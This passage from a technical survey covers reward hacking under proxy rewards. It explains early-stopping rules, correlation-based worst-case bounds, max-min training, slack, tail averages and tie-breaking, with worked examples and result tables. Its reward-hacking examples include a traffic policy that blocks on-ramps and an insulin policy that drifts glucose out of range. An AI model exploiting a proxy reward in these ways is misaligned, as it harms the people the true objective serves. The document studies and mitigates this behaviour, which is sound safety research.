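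Karwowski and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule that training on the proxy should stop before the first step that fails the test. The rate never rises along the steepest path, so later steps would fail too. The rule is stricter than the unanimity requirement. Suppose the first step raises a candidate's return by 3 and the second would lower it by 1. The policy after the second step would still be 2 better than the baseline under that candidate, but the rule stops training after the first step.

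### What stopping early costs

At the stopping point, the next step would almost always lower the return under some candidates and raise it under most of the others. If the true reward is one of the candidates under which the return would rise, stopping misses that increase.

To measure this loss, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial tasks, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, a walk along a cliff edge, trees of choices, and tasks with random transitions and up to 512 states. For each task, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random and blended the two into ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. They trained policies on each proxy with increasing intensity, starting from random behaviour. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true return ended below its peak.

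The stopping rule prevented every one of these drops. It also cost a lot:

| Task | Mean true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid, rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid, reward at the end | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The ranges cover two training methods, which gave similar results. Individual runs varied widely. Stopping early lost essentially everything in some runs, while in others it left the policy with more true reward than it would otherwise have had. Losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. In the four fifths of runs without a drop, stopping early could only lose reward or make no difference.

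These tasks favour the rule in one respect, because the researchers made both rewards and so knew the angle between them, whereas a developer has to estimate it. An estimate that is too large is safe but stops training sooner than necessary, while one that is too small can leave the policy as bad as it would be without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method for cases where avoiding a drop is essential, and suggest that a developer could collect more information about the reward when the rule stops training.

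### From angles to correlations

Later work replaced the angle with a correlation, which is easier to estimate from data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation with the true reward is some $r>0$, measured over the states and actions that the baseline visits. Outside those states and actions, the two rewards can differ by any amount. The definition is based on how people choose proxies. A traffic engineer might use average speed to stand for short journey times because the two go together in ordinary traffic. In the paper's traffic simulator, a policy trained on speed alone made self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left drivers on the ramps stuck indefinitely.

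They call this reward hacking, which they define as training on the proxy until the true return is below the baseline's. Their bound on the true gain has two ingredients. The first is the normalized proxy gain $G$, the policy's gain under the proxy divided by the proxy's standard deviation under the baseline. The second is the chi-squared divergence $D$, which measures how far the new occupancy measure is from the baseline's. With the frequencies rescaled to add up to one,

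$$D=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(d^{\pi}(s,a)-d^{\pi_0}(s,a)\bigr)^2}{d^{\pi_0}(s,a)}.$$

For any policy that takes only actions that the baseline also takes in the same states, and visits no new states, the bound is

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\Bigl(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\Bigr),$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation under the baseline. Despite the factor $1/r$, a lower correlation never makes the bound larger, because the penalty for divergence grows too.

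Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve the underlying problem exactly. They take every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy as a candidate, fix the candidates' mean and variance under the baseline, and find the one that is worst for a given policy. With the standard deviation set to one, the policy's smallest gain is

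$$r\,G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-G^2}.$$

As in the earlier angle argument, a correlation is the cosine of an angle, with each state-action pair weighted by how often the baseline visits it. $G$ is the part of the change that lies along the proxy, and $\sqrt{D-G^2}$ is the part at right angles to it. Under the worst candidate, the first part has weight $r$, and the second part counts against the policy with weight $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

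### The collapse threshold

The smallest gain is positive only if $rG$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{D-G^2}$, so $G$ must be positive. Squaring both sides gives $r^2G^2>(1-r^2)(D-G^2)$, and collecting the terms in $G^2$ leaves

$$\frac{G}{\sqrt D}\ >\ \sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The ratio on the left is the cosine of the angle between the change and the proxy, so it's never above 1. If no policy reaches the threshold, the guaranteed gain is zero and the developer keeps the baseline.

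| Correlation $r$ | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound becomes positive at exactly the same point, so solving the worst case exactly doesn't make any policy acceptable that their bound rejects. It does give a larger guarantee for policies that pass, which can change which policy looks best. Knowing a lower limit on the correlation is also enough, because a higher correlation raises the smallest gain for any policy that passes.

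For example, suppose a prompt has four possible answers, which the proxy scores at 7, 5, 3 and 1. The baseline picks one at random, so the mean score is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.24. Compare a policy that shifts probability towards the better answers with one that always gives the best:

| Chance of each answer | $G$ | $\sqrt D$ | Ratio | Smallest gain, $r=0.3$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
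| 50%, 33%, 17%, 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.22 | +0.52 | +0.67 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.34 | 1.73 | 0.77 | −0.64 | +0.16 | +0.73 |

The first policy changes each answer's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the average. Its ratio is therefore 1, and it passes at any positive correlation. Always giving the best answer passes only if $r$ is above 0.63. At $r=0.9$ it has the larger guarantee, because the proxy is then reliable enough to follow more closely. (Laidlaw and colleagues' bound for the first policy at $r=0.7$ is 0.30, compared with the exact 0.52.)

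As with stochastic dominance, a failing policy still fails when it is used only some of the time, because $G$ and $\sqrt D$ shrink in the same proportion and their ratio stays the same.

### When the threshold is out of reach

With a single prompt, a ratio of 1 is always available if the baseline gives every answer some probability and the proxy scores them differently, but with several prompts it may not be. For example, the same four answers could be split between two equally common prompts, with the answers scoring 7 and 5 belonging to one and those scoring 3 and 1 to the other. The baseline again picks at random between the two answers to each prompt.

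The scores have the same mean and standard deviation as before, but users choose the prompts, so the assistant can no longer move probability from the answer scoring 1 to the one scoring 7. At best, it can give the better answer to each prompt. Its ratio is then 0.45, the highest any policy can reach. At a correlation of $r=0.7$, the smallest gain is −0.33, so the assistant returns to the baseline policy. The same happens at every correlation below 0.89.

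One candidate shows why. Suppose the true scores are 5 and 7 for the first prompt's answers and 1 and 3 for the second's. Their correlation with the proxy is 0.6, although they reverse its ranking of the two answers to each prompt. The proxy is right only about which prompt has higher-scoring answers, which doesn't help the assistant choose between answers to the same prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score before measuring the correlation would remove the problem in this example.

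In general, the square of the largest possible ratio is the share of the proxy's variance that the policy can control. In the example that share is 20%. A guaranteed gain requires a share above 91% at $r=0.3$, 51% at $r=0.7$ and 19% at $r=0.9$. Longer tasks impose further restrictions, because an agent can't visit a state more often without also visiting the states that lead to it. A hospital policy's proxy might depend mostly on how ill patients are when they arrive. It could then correlate highly with the true reward without guaranteeing any improvement. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this problem because, before measuring the angle, they use a projection to discard the parts of a reward that no policy can affect.

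Comparing occupancy measures is also important in longer tasks. Developers of language models usually penalise differences between the two policies' choices in each state instead. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made choices close to the baseline's, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on differences in choices can guarantee a lower bound on the true gain. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt.

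State-action pairs that the baseline never visits are a separate obstacle. The correlation is measured only over the baseline's own behaviour, so a candidate reward can take any value on the other pairs, however low. A policy that visits such a pair even once in a million steps therefore has no lower limit on its gain, even at $r=1$. If the baseline always takes the same action in each state, every different policy must at some point take an action that the baseline never takes in that state, so the baseline is the only policy left.

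Rare pairs are nearly as restrictive. If the baseline takes an action 0.01% of the time and a new policy takes it 1% of the time, this one change adds 0.98 to $D$. A developer can therefore use such a guarantee to make good behaviour more common, but can hardly use it to introduce new behaviour.

### Results in five simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and language-model training. The true reward was known in each setting but not used in training, though for the language model a larger reward model stood in for it. Without a penalty, training on the proxy produced policies that earned less true reward than the baseline in all five settings. In traffic control, the true return fell from the baseline's −2,280 to −57,380. With the chi-squared penalty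 on occupancy measures, it was −1,150, and the policies in the other four settings also beat the baseline. These results use the best penalty strength, and Liu and colleagues point out that choosing it required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

Liu and colleagues used the same five settings and trained policies to maximise the exact worst case, a method they call Max-Min. They tried several values of $r$ and chose one for each setting based on its worst-case results. The true returns below are in each task's own units. The worst-case returns are in standard deviations, with the baseline defined as zero.

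| Setting | $r$ | True return, baseline | Laidlaw and colleagues | Max-Min | Worst case, Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
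| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

In all five settings, Max-Min had a better worst-case return than the earlier method, often by a very large factor, and a higher true return than the baseline. Its true return was higher than the earlier method's in two of the five. But every worst-case return in the table is negative, and none of these policies reached the threshold that would guarantee doing at least as well as the baseline. A developer who required that guarantee would have kept the baseline in all five settings and missed an improvement in each.

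The negative figures don't prove that the baseline had collapsed. The baseline scores zero, so an exact search could never return a negative figure, and the training must have failed to find the best policy. The training uses a second neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state-action pair, and errors in that estimate directly affect $D$. We don't know whether some other policy would have had a positive worst case.

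The worst-case figures also leave out trajectories with pairs that the baseline was never observed visiting, because some figures would otherwise have no lower limit. In the tomato task, a version of the earlier method with a better-trained second network had a worst case of −1.09, better than Max-Min's −1.37, but it spent about three times as long as Max-Min in unseen pairs. Max-Min does better only if the reward for an unseen pair could be more than about 13,000 standard deviations below the baseline's average. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the second network detected no unseen pairs for any method, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed them.

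### Choosing the correlation

The choice of $r$ made a large difference to the true return. For four of the settings, Liu and colleagues report Max-Min's results at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, five of which are shown here:

| Setting | Baseline | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Values of $r$ that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −1,428 | −750 | −1,034 | −1,399 | −1,337 | 2 of 9 |
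| Pandemic | −12.0 | −18.5 | −19.3 | −13.8 | −11.0 | −11.1 | 3 of 9 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −169.3 | −118.3 | −125.1 | −51.7 | −48.2 | 3 of 9 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 0.1 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 of 9 |

The trained policy was worse than the baseline under the true reward in 23 of the 36 cases. Liu and colleagues also tested Laidlaw and colleagues' method, setting its penalty from the same values of $r$. It did little better, beating the baseline in 15 of the 36 cases, though Liu and colleagues note that these values cover only a narrow range of penalties.

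The poor results at low $r$ are surprising, because a low $r$ means a more hostile set of candidates, which should push the policy towards the baseline. At $r=0.1$, the policies were far below the baseline in all four settings. Failed optimisation seems a better explanation than excessive caution, which is the one Liu and colleagues give, because a search that was merely too cautious would have returned the baseline. A developer should therefore compute the trained policy's worst-case gain, and keep the baseline if that gain is negative, instead of assuming that a cautious objective has produced a cautious policy.

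Choosing $r$ by its worst-case return is also misleading, because each value has its own candidate set, and a higher $r$ automatically gives a better worst-case return for any policy with a positive proxy gain. It would be better to measure the correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the baseline's behaviour, for instance from experts, and using the lower end of a confidence interval for $r$. If 100 independent samples gave an estimate of 0.7, the lower end of a 95% interval would be 0.58, and the ratio needed would rise from 0.71 to 0.81. With 1,000 samples, the ratio would be 0.75. A developer would need more samples if they came from the same trajectories, because steps within a trajectory resemble each other. Sampling the baseline also gives no information about the pairs it never visits, however large the sample.

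### Restricting the candidates to known features

Many of the rewards that have the required correlation with the proxy are absurd. The worst candidate for a traffic policy may penalise one exact arrangement of cars only because the new policy produces it more often. Liu and colleagues exclude such rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown weights that can't be negative. Syed and Schapire used the same kind of knowledge to avoid collapse in apprenticeship learning, and Liu and colleagues combine it with a required correlation.

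In the example with two prompts, let one feature be 1 for the better answer to each prompt and 0 for the other, and let a second feature be 1 for both answers to the first prompt and 0 for both answers to the second. The proxy is then twice the first feature plus four times the second, plus a constant. The candidate that reversed both choices has a weight of −2 on the first feature, so the restriction excludes it. Before the restriction, always giving the better answer could lower the return by 0.33 at $r=0.7$; now it can't lower the return under any candidate. The guaranteed gain may still be zero, because a reward that depends only on the second feature has a correlation of 0.89 with the proxy and is the same for both answers to a prompt.

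Features also keep a candidate from making the reward arbitrarily low in states the baseline never visits, provided the reward there depends on the same features and weights. This works only if every feature varies independently enough under the baseline. If a feature never varies, the baseline's behaviour puts no limit on its weight.

Liu and colleagues trained policies under this assumption in the traffic and pandemic tasks, where suitable features were available. They measured the worst case first with the proxy's features and then with the true reward's. In the traffic task, the true reward depends on journey time, while the proxy uses speed. In the pandemic task, the true reward includes a political cost that the proxy leaves out. The baseline is again zero.

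| Method | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Max-Min with features | +0.20 | −0.12 | +0.65 | −0.17 |

With the proxy's features, the restricted method had a worst case above the baseline's, which general Max-Min never achieved. The restricted method also had higher true returns than general Max-Min, at −675 in traffic and −9.9 in the pandemic task. But its worst-case guarantee disappeared in both tasks when the features were those of the true reward. General Max-Min was unaffected because it did not rely on the list of features, though its worst case in the pandemic task was still lower than the restricted method's.

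To simplify the calculation, Liu and colleagues first transform the features so that they are uncorrelated under the baseline, and then require non-negative weights on the transformed features. Unless the original features were already uncorrelated, this isn't the same as requiring non-negative weights on the originals. If speed and acceleration rise and fall together, for instance, a transformed feature could be speed minus some amount of acceleration. A developer who is sure that each original feature is good would need to constrain the original weights instead, which means solving a slightly harder problem numerically.

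## Slack and partial agreement

If no policy improves on the baseline under every candidate reward, a developer can relax the requirement, either by tolerating small losses or by accepting a policy that improves under only most of the candidates. Either change makes more policies available but weakens the guarantee that users will be no worse off whichever candidate is right.

### Allowing small losses

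Slack is the amount $\varepsilon$ by which a gain may fall below zero before the developer rejects the policy. The unanimity requirement then becomes

$$g_r(\pi)\ \ge\ -\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } r\in\mathcal{R}.$$

Many policies may pass, so the developer also needs an objective to maximise. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a common form of language-model training that optimises some objectives and holds the others above minimum thresholds. Here, each threshold would be the baseline's return minus $\varepsilon$.

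In the earlier example with a medium-length answer M, a long answer L and a short answer S, no policy improves on M under all four reward models. Suppose the developer sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.5. These are the gains over M:

| Policy | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | +4 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Always S | −1 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| L 12.5%, M 87.5% | +0.5 | −0.125 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| L 10%, S 90% | −0.5 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +0.05 |

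The third policy has the largest gain under R1 that the slack allows. R4 limits L the most. Always giving L would lose 4 under R4, so without any S, L can have a probability of at most 0.5/4 = 0.125. Adding some S would allow slightly more L but reduce the overall gain under R1.

If the developer instead maximises the gain under R2, the last policy is best. The slack is the same, but the assistant now nearly always gives the short answer. The developer's choice of which reward to maximise can therefore matter more than the amount of slack.

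If the true reward is one of the candidates or a mixture of them, the true gain can't be below −0.5. But the developer should expect to lose the full 0.5 if R4 is right, because the first solution uses all the slack available under R4. *Safety Game* (2025) studies a method for choosing among a language model's possible answers under a cap on risk. It proves that using the full allowance is typical: if reward and risk trade off and the best unrestricted choice would exceed the cap, every optimal choice has risk exactly equal to the cap.

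A blocking mixture limits the gain that slack allows. Under an equal mixture of R1 and R4, no policy has a positive gain, so the gain under R1 can't exceed the loss under R4. More generally, if some blocking mixture gives a candidate a weight of $w$, slack of $\varepsilon$ allows a gain of at most $\varepsilon(1-w)/w$ under that candidate. A tiny amount of slack ends the collapse but allows only a tiny improvement.

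Slack can also fix infeasibility caused by limited data. In the hospital study's test, slack roughly equal to the safety allowance would let the clinicians' policy pass. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) calculates how many samples are enough to find a nearly optimal policy that misses each constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. The number grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the slack takes about four times as much data.

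### The price of each veto

Under the unanimity requirement, a policy is ruled out if it fails the constraint for even one candidate reward. Each constraint's multiplier is the rate at which the best attainable objective rises as the developer allows more slack under that candidate. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) interprets the multipliers on its reward thresholds in the same way.

In the solution that maximises R1, the multipliers for R2 and R3 are zero, because their losses are still smaller than the slack allows. R4's multiplier is 1, so every extra 0.1 of slack under R4 adds 0.1 to the gain under R1. This price holds only for a while. If the slack under R2 and R3 stays at 0.5, it changes as follows:

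| Slack under R4 | Price of R4's veto | Gain under R1 at the end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 to 1.19 | 0.4 | 0.875 |
| Above 1.19 | 0 | 0.875 |

At 0.67, the slack under R3 runs out, and the developer can use more L only by also adding S. At 1.19, the assistant gives L with probability 3/8 and S otherwise, and the limit under R3 prevents any further gain. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) prove that the return gained from each extra unit of slack never rises as slack increases. The best attainable return is a concave function of the slack, even though return is not concave in the policy.

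Training algorithms usually find each multiplier by trial and error, raising it while the policy violates the corresponding constraint and lowering it otherwise. In an experiment in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier on a language model's harm limit rose until the model met the limit and then fell. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful but less harmless. For a single limit, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reduces the search to a convex problem in one variable, which replaces tuning the penalty by hand.

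A fixed penalty can't always replace a limit, for the same reason that training on a worst-case mixture can fail. Suppose the developer maximises the gain under R1 plus $\lambda$ times the gain under R4, with no limits. The best policy is L if $\lambda$ is below 1, M if it is between 1 and 2, and S if it is above 2. The policy with 12.5% L is optimal only when $\lambda$ is exactly 1, and it then ties with policies that break the limit. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a single combined reward will enforce separate requirements. Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the baseline, which makes the best policy change gradually with $\lambda$, so the right $\lambda$ is easier to find.

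### Losses that add up over updates

Developers update their assistants repeatedly, and the natural baseline for each version is the one before. With slack, small losses can then add up, so after $k$ updates the return under a candidate reward could be $k\varepsilon$ below where it started, even though every update passed.

If the developer keeps maximising R1 with a slack of 0.5, each update raises the probability of L by 0.125. After eight updates, the assistant always gives L. Its return has fallen by 4 under R4 and by 3 under R3, although no single update lowered either by more than 0.5.

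The developer can prevent this by comparing every version with the original baseline. The total loss under any candidate then never exceeds $\varepsilon$, however many updates there are. The standard form of constrained training in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is similar, because each successive policy's cost must stay below the same fixed limit. If the developer can no longer run the original assistant, they can instead shrink the slack at each update. For example, slacks of 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and so on add up to no more than 0.5.

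Without slack, comparing each version with the last is safe in principle, since updates that never lower a return can't lower it in total. But estimation error can let through an update that does lower a return, and such errors accumulate over successive updates.

### Agreement among most candidates

The developer could instead require an improvement under only a certain share of the candidates. If three out of four are enough, the assistant can switch to S, which is better under R2, R3 and R4. The loss under R1 is 1, but the rule would also allow a loss of 1,000.

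The outcome of a vote also depends on which models are in the ensemble. Adding R3 to an ensemble with R2 and R4 doesn't affect the unanimity requirement, but under a share rule R3 counts as a full vote. Without R3, only two of the three remaining models favour S, so S would fail a 75% requirement. A developer who trains several similar reward models could therefore change the result without learning anything about which reward is right.

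A related rule ignores the least probable candidates, up to a total probability of, say, 5%. If R1 has a 4% chance of being right, the assistant can switch to S with a 96% chance of doing no worse. The rule avoids counting near-copies as separate evidence if the developer divides the probability between them. However, it does not limit the loss if R1 is right. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, make this objection to constraints on individual prompts that need to hold only with high probability, because these allow arbitrarily large violations on rare prompts.

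Share rules are also harder to analyse mathematically. Suppose a policy must do no worse under two of three candidates. One policy has gains of +1, +1 and −3, and another has gains of −3, +1 and +1. Both pass, but choosing between them by coin toss gives average gains of −1, +1 and −1, which fails. The permitted policies therefore no longer form a convex set, and the absence of a blocking mixture is not enough to determine whether an improvement exists. The developer may have to solve a separate linear programme for each set of candidates to ignore. With 20 reward models and four to ignore, there are 4,845 such sets.

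### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk avoids both problems by averaging the gain over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of candidates, weighted by probability. If candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$, this tail average is

$$\min_w\ \sum_i w_i\,g_{r_i}(\pi)\qquad\text{with}\quad 0\le w_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Maximizing the tail average gives the same game as in the exact condition for collapse, except that the opponent can't give any candidate a weight above $p_i/\alpha$. Some policy has a positive tail average if and only if no blocking mixture stays within those caps.

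In the example, suppose the four reward models are equally probable:

| Worst fraction averaged | Best policy | Tail average | Gain under R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (one model) | M | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | M | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | S | 0.17 | −1 |
| 100% | S | 0.63 | −1 |

The collapse ends once $\alpha$ exceeds 62.5%, because every blocking mixture gives at least one candidate a weight of 0.4 or more, and the caps are then below 0.4. With a 75% tail, the developer accepts a loss of 1 under R1, but a loss of more than 1.5 would make S's tail average negative. Larger gains under the other candidates in the tail must offset a larger loss, whereas a share rule doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

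Tail averages are most useful when a few candidates disagree with many others. In the earlier case, nineteen reward models agree and a twentieth is the exact opposite of one of them. A policy might gain 1 under each of the nineteen and lose 1 under the twentieth. It fails the unanimity requirement, but its average gain over the worst four models is 0.5.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) use this measure in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They infer a probability for each candidate reward from demonstrations and maximise a weighted sum of the average and tail-average return. One version measures returns relative to the demonstrator's, as a gain does. With a finite sample of rewards, the problem is still a linear programme. The guarantee depends on how accurate the inferred probabilities are. Even if they are right, the policy can be worse than the demonstrator's under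 some rewards.

### Almost stochastic dominance

The stochastic dominance test can also be relaxed. In the earlier example, a new policy that returned 10 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise failed the test against a baseline that always returned 5, although almost anyone would choose the new policy. *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002) introduces almost stochastic dominance for such cases.

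Let $F_\pi(x)$ be the probability that a policy's return is at most $x$. First-order dominance requires the new policy's curve never to be above the baseline's. The relaxed version allows the curve to be above it in places, as long as the area of those parts is at most a fraction $\eta$ of the total area between the curves, with $\eta$ below one half:

$$\int\max\bigl(F_\pi(x)-F_{\pi_0}(x),0\bigr)\,dx\ \le\ \eta\int\bigl|F_\pi(x)-F_{\pi_0}(x)\bigr|\,dx.$$

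In the example, the new policy's curve is 0.1 above the baseline's between returns of 4 and 5, an area of 0.1. Between 5 and 10 it is 0.9 below the baseline's, an area of 4.5. The violation is 0.1 out of a total area of 4.6, so the policy passes if $\eta$ is at least 2.2%.

A policy that passes the relaxed test has at least as high an expected utility as the baseline for every increasing utility function whose steepest slope is at most $1/\eta-1$ times its shallowest. At the threshold in the example, the largest allowed ratio is 45. The utility function that blocked the new policy gave no extra value to increases in return above 5, so its ratio was infinite and the relaxed test excludes it. As $\eta$ approaches one half, only the average return matters.

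The developer gives up protection against rare disasters. Suppose a policy returns −1,000 once in 10,000 times and 10 otherwise. Its violation is 0.1005 out of 5.1, or just under 2%, so it passes at the same $\eta$.

### Letting the cost decide how far to relax

Choosing a slack for each candidate in advance is hard because the developer doesn't know how much improvement each constraint prevents. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) instead sets the slack during training. The developer specifies a penalty $h(u)$ for relaxing the constraints by amounts $u_1,\dots,u_n$, and the method maximises the objective minus this penalty. At the solution, each constraint's multiplier equals the rate at which the penalty rises as that constraint is relaxed further. The developer would benefit from relaxing a constraint whose multiplier was above this rate, or tightening one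 whose multiplier was below it.

With a quadratic cost, $h(u)=\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i u_i^2$, each slack is simply the multiplier divided by $\beta$, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows in a later use of the method. Here is the result for the four reward models, again maximising the gain under R1:

| Method | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack of 0.5 for each | +0.50 | −0.13 | −0.38 | −0.50 |
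| Resilient, $\beta=1$ | +0.62 | −0.11 | −0.46 | −0.63 |

The assistant gives L with probability 0.16 and S with probability 0.02. Doubling $\beta$ would halve these probabilities, and therefore the gain and all the losses. The largest loss is under R4, which conflicts most with R1.

Ding and colleagues extend the method to reinforcement learning, including problems whose original constraints are infeasible. They suggest using it when several rewards represent people's preferences and nobody knows what minimum to set for each. In one experiment, a robot had to spend as much time as possible in a main area and a minimum amount of time in each of two others, but it couldn't meet both minimums. A method with fixed constraints produced a policy that never monitored the main area. The resilient method relaxed the minimums and split the robot's time among all three areas.

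Hounie and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models, giving each training example its own slack. In one task, the trained model has to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model while refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The penalty depends on both the number and size of the violations. They report that the method reduces the largest violations while mostly preserving performance. A developer could use the same approach to compare policies prompt by prompt, where a few difficult prompts might otherwise block a change that improves all the others.

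### The harm that slack lets in

The unanimity requirement is meant to prevent harm under any reward that might be right, and slack allows some of that harm. This objection is more serious for resilient methods, because they relax a constraint most where it prevents the most improvement, and that may be where the constraint protects someone.

An experiment in *Resilient Constrained Learning* shows who can lose. Several clients, each with its own data, trained a shared image classifier, and the constraints kept each client's error close to the average. Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy under the resilient method and under fixed constraints, and compared those with the same rank:

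| Data and degree of imbalance | Ranks that improved | Largest rise (points) | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 |

Most clients gained a little, but a few lost a lot. The resilient method gave more slack to clients with more examples of the rarer classes. But with strict constraints, some clients had larger violations on new data than they did under the resilient method. This suggests that forcing a model to meet very strict limits on its training data can make it less reliable on other data.

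Slack, like the unanimity requirement, applies to averages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a limit on expected cost permits visits to states with very high cost if they are rare enough. For example, an average loss of 0.5 could come from one answer in a thousand that is 500 worse. A developer who worries about disasters therefore needs a separate limit on them, regardless of how much slack is allowed.

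The developer can also allow slack only under candidates where a loss would be tolerable. If R4 measured safety, for example, the developer could give it no slack. No policy could then improve on M under R1, but the policy that gives S 90% of the time would still pass, because it needs slack only under R1 and gains slightly under R4. The scale of R1's scores determines how bad a loss of 0.5 under R1 would be.

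Once the developer has chosen a limit, the new policy could still exceed it unnoticed. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by training the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the harm limit and then testing it on prompts kept out of training. The model passes only if a statistical upper bound on its average harm is within the limit. Otherwise, the method reports that it found no solution, and the developer may go back to the base model.

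Suppose a model's average harm score is 0.3 below the limit and the scores have a standard deviation of 5. With 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper bound is about 0.26 above the average, so the model passes. With 500 prompts, the bound is about 0.37 above the average, so it fails. A return to the base model is therefore more likely when data are scarce. The test also relies on the model that scores harm, and it doesn't ensure that the base model meets the limit. Still, it separates the harm the developer decided to tolerate from harm caused by estimation error.

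### Choosing among ties

Sometimes an improvement is available without slack, but the solver doesn't return it. In the earlier example with answers A, B and D, the guaranteed gain was zero, although B was better than the baseline, A, under one reward model and no worse under the other. A solver that maximises only the worst gain could return either A or B, because both have a worst gain of zero.

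*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) studies such ties when the transition probabilities are uncertain. A best-effort policy is the counterpart of a Pareto-optimal one, but it is compared with other policies across possible transition probabilities instead of candidate rewards. The paper's method selects the policies with the highest worst-case return, then keeps those with the highest best-case return. If several remain, it compares how quickly their returns change as the transition probabilities move away from either extreme.

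The researchers tested the method on grids in which a robot could make each move in two ways. One had a fixed chance of slipping, and the other had an unknown chance that was never higher. Both had the same worst case, but the second could do better, so only the second was best-effort. PRISM, a standard program for such problems, chose the second option in 85–90% of states when the researchers listed that option first, but in only 21–23% when they listed it last. Adding the method's second step raised the share to 100% in every test and less than doubled the running time.

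The definition therefore applies directly to candidate rewards, but the second step carries over less well. Two policies with gains of (+2, 0, 0) and (+2, +1, 0) have the same worst and best cases, although the second policy is better. Comparing rates of change doesn't separate them either. Return is linear in the reward, so policies that tie under two candidates also tie under every mixture of the two.

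If the list of candidate rewards is finite, the developer can use a simpler method, a linear programme that maximises the total gain over all candidates while requiring every gain to be at least zero. The result is always Pareto-optimal, because any policy that was better under one candidate and no worse under the others would also meet this requirement and have a higher total gain. In the example with A, B and D, this method selects B.

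Breaking ties in this way does not relax the unanimity requirement, because when the guaranteed gain is zero, the tied policies are exactly those that meet it. It therefore makes sense to try tie-breaking before introducing slack. It would not help with R1 to R4, because M is the only policy that meets the requirement. Abate and colleagues suggest extending their method to policies whose worst case is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, which would combine tie-breaking with slack.

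## Normalization of the candidate rewards

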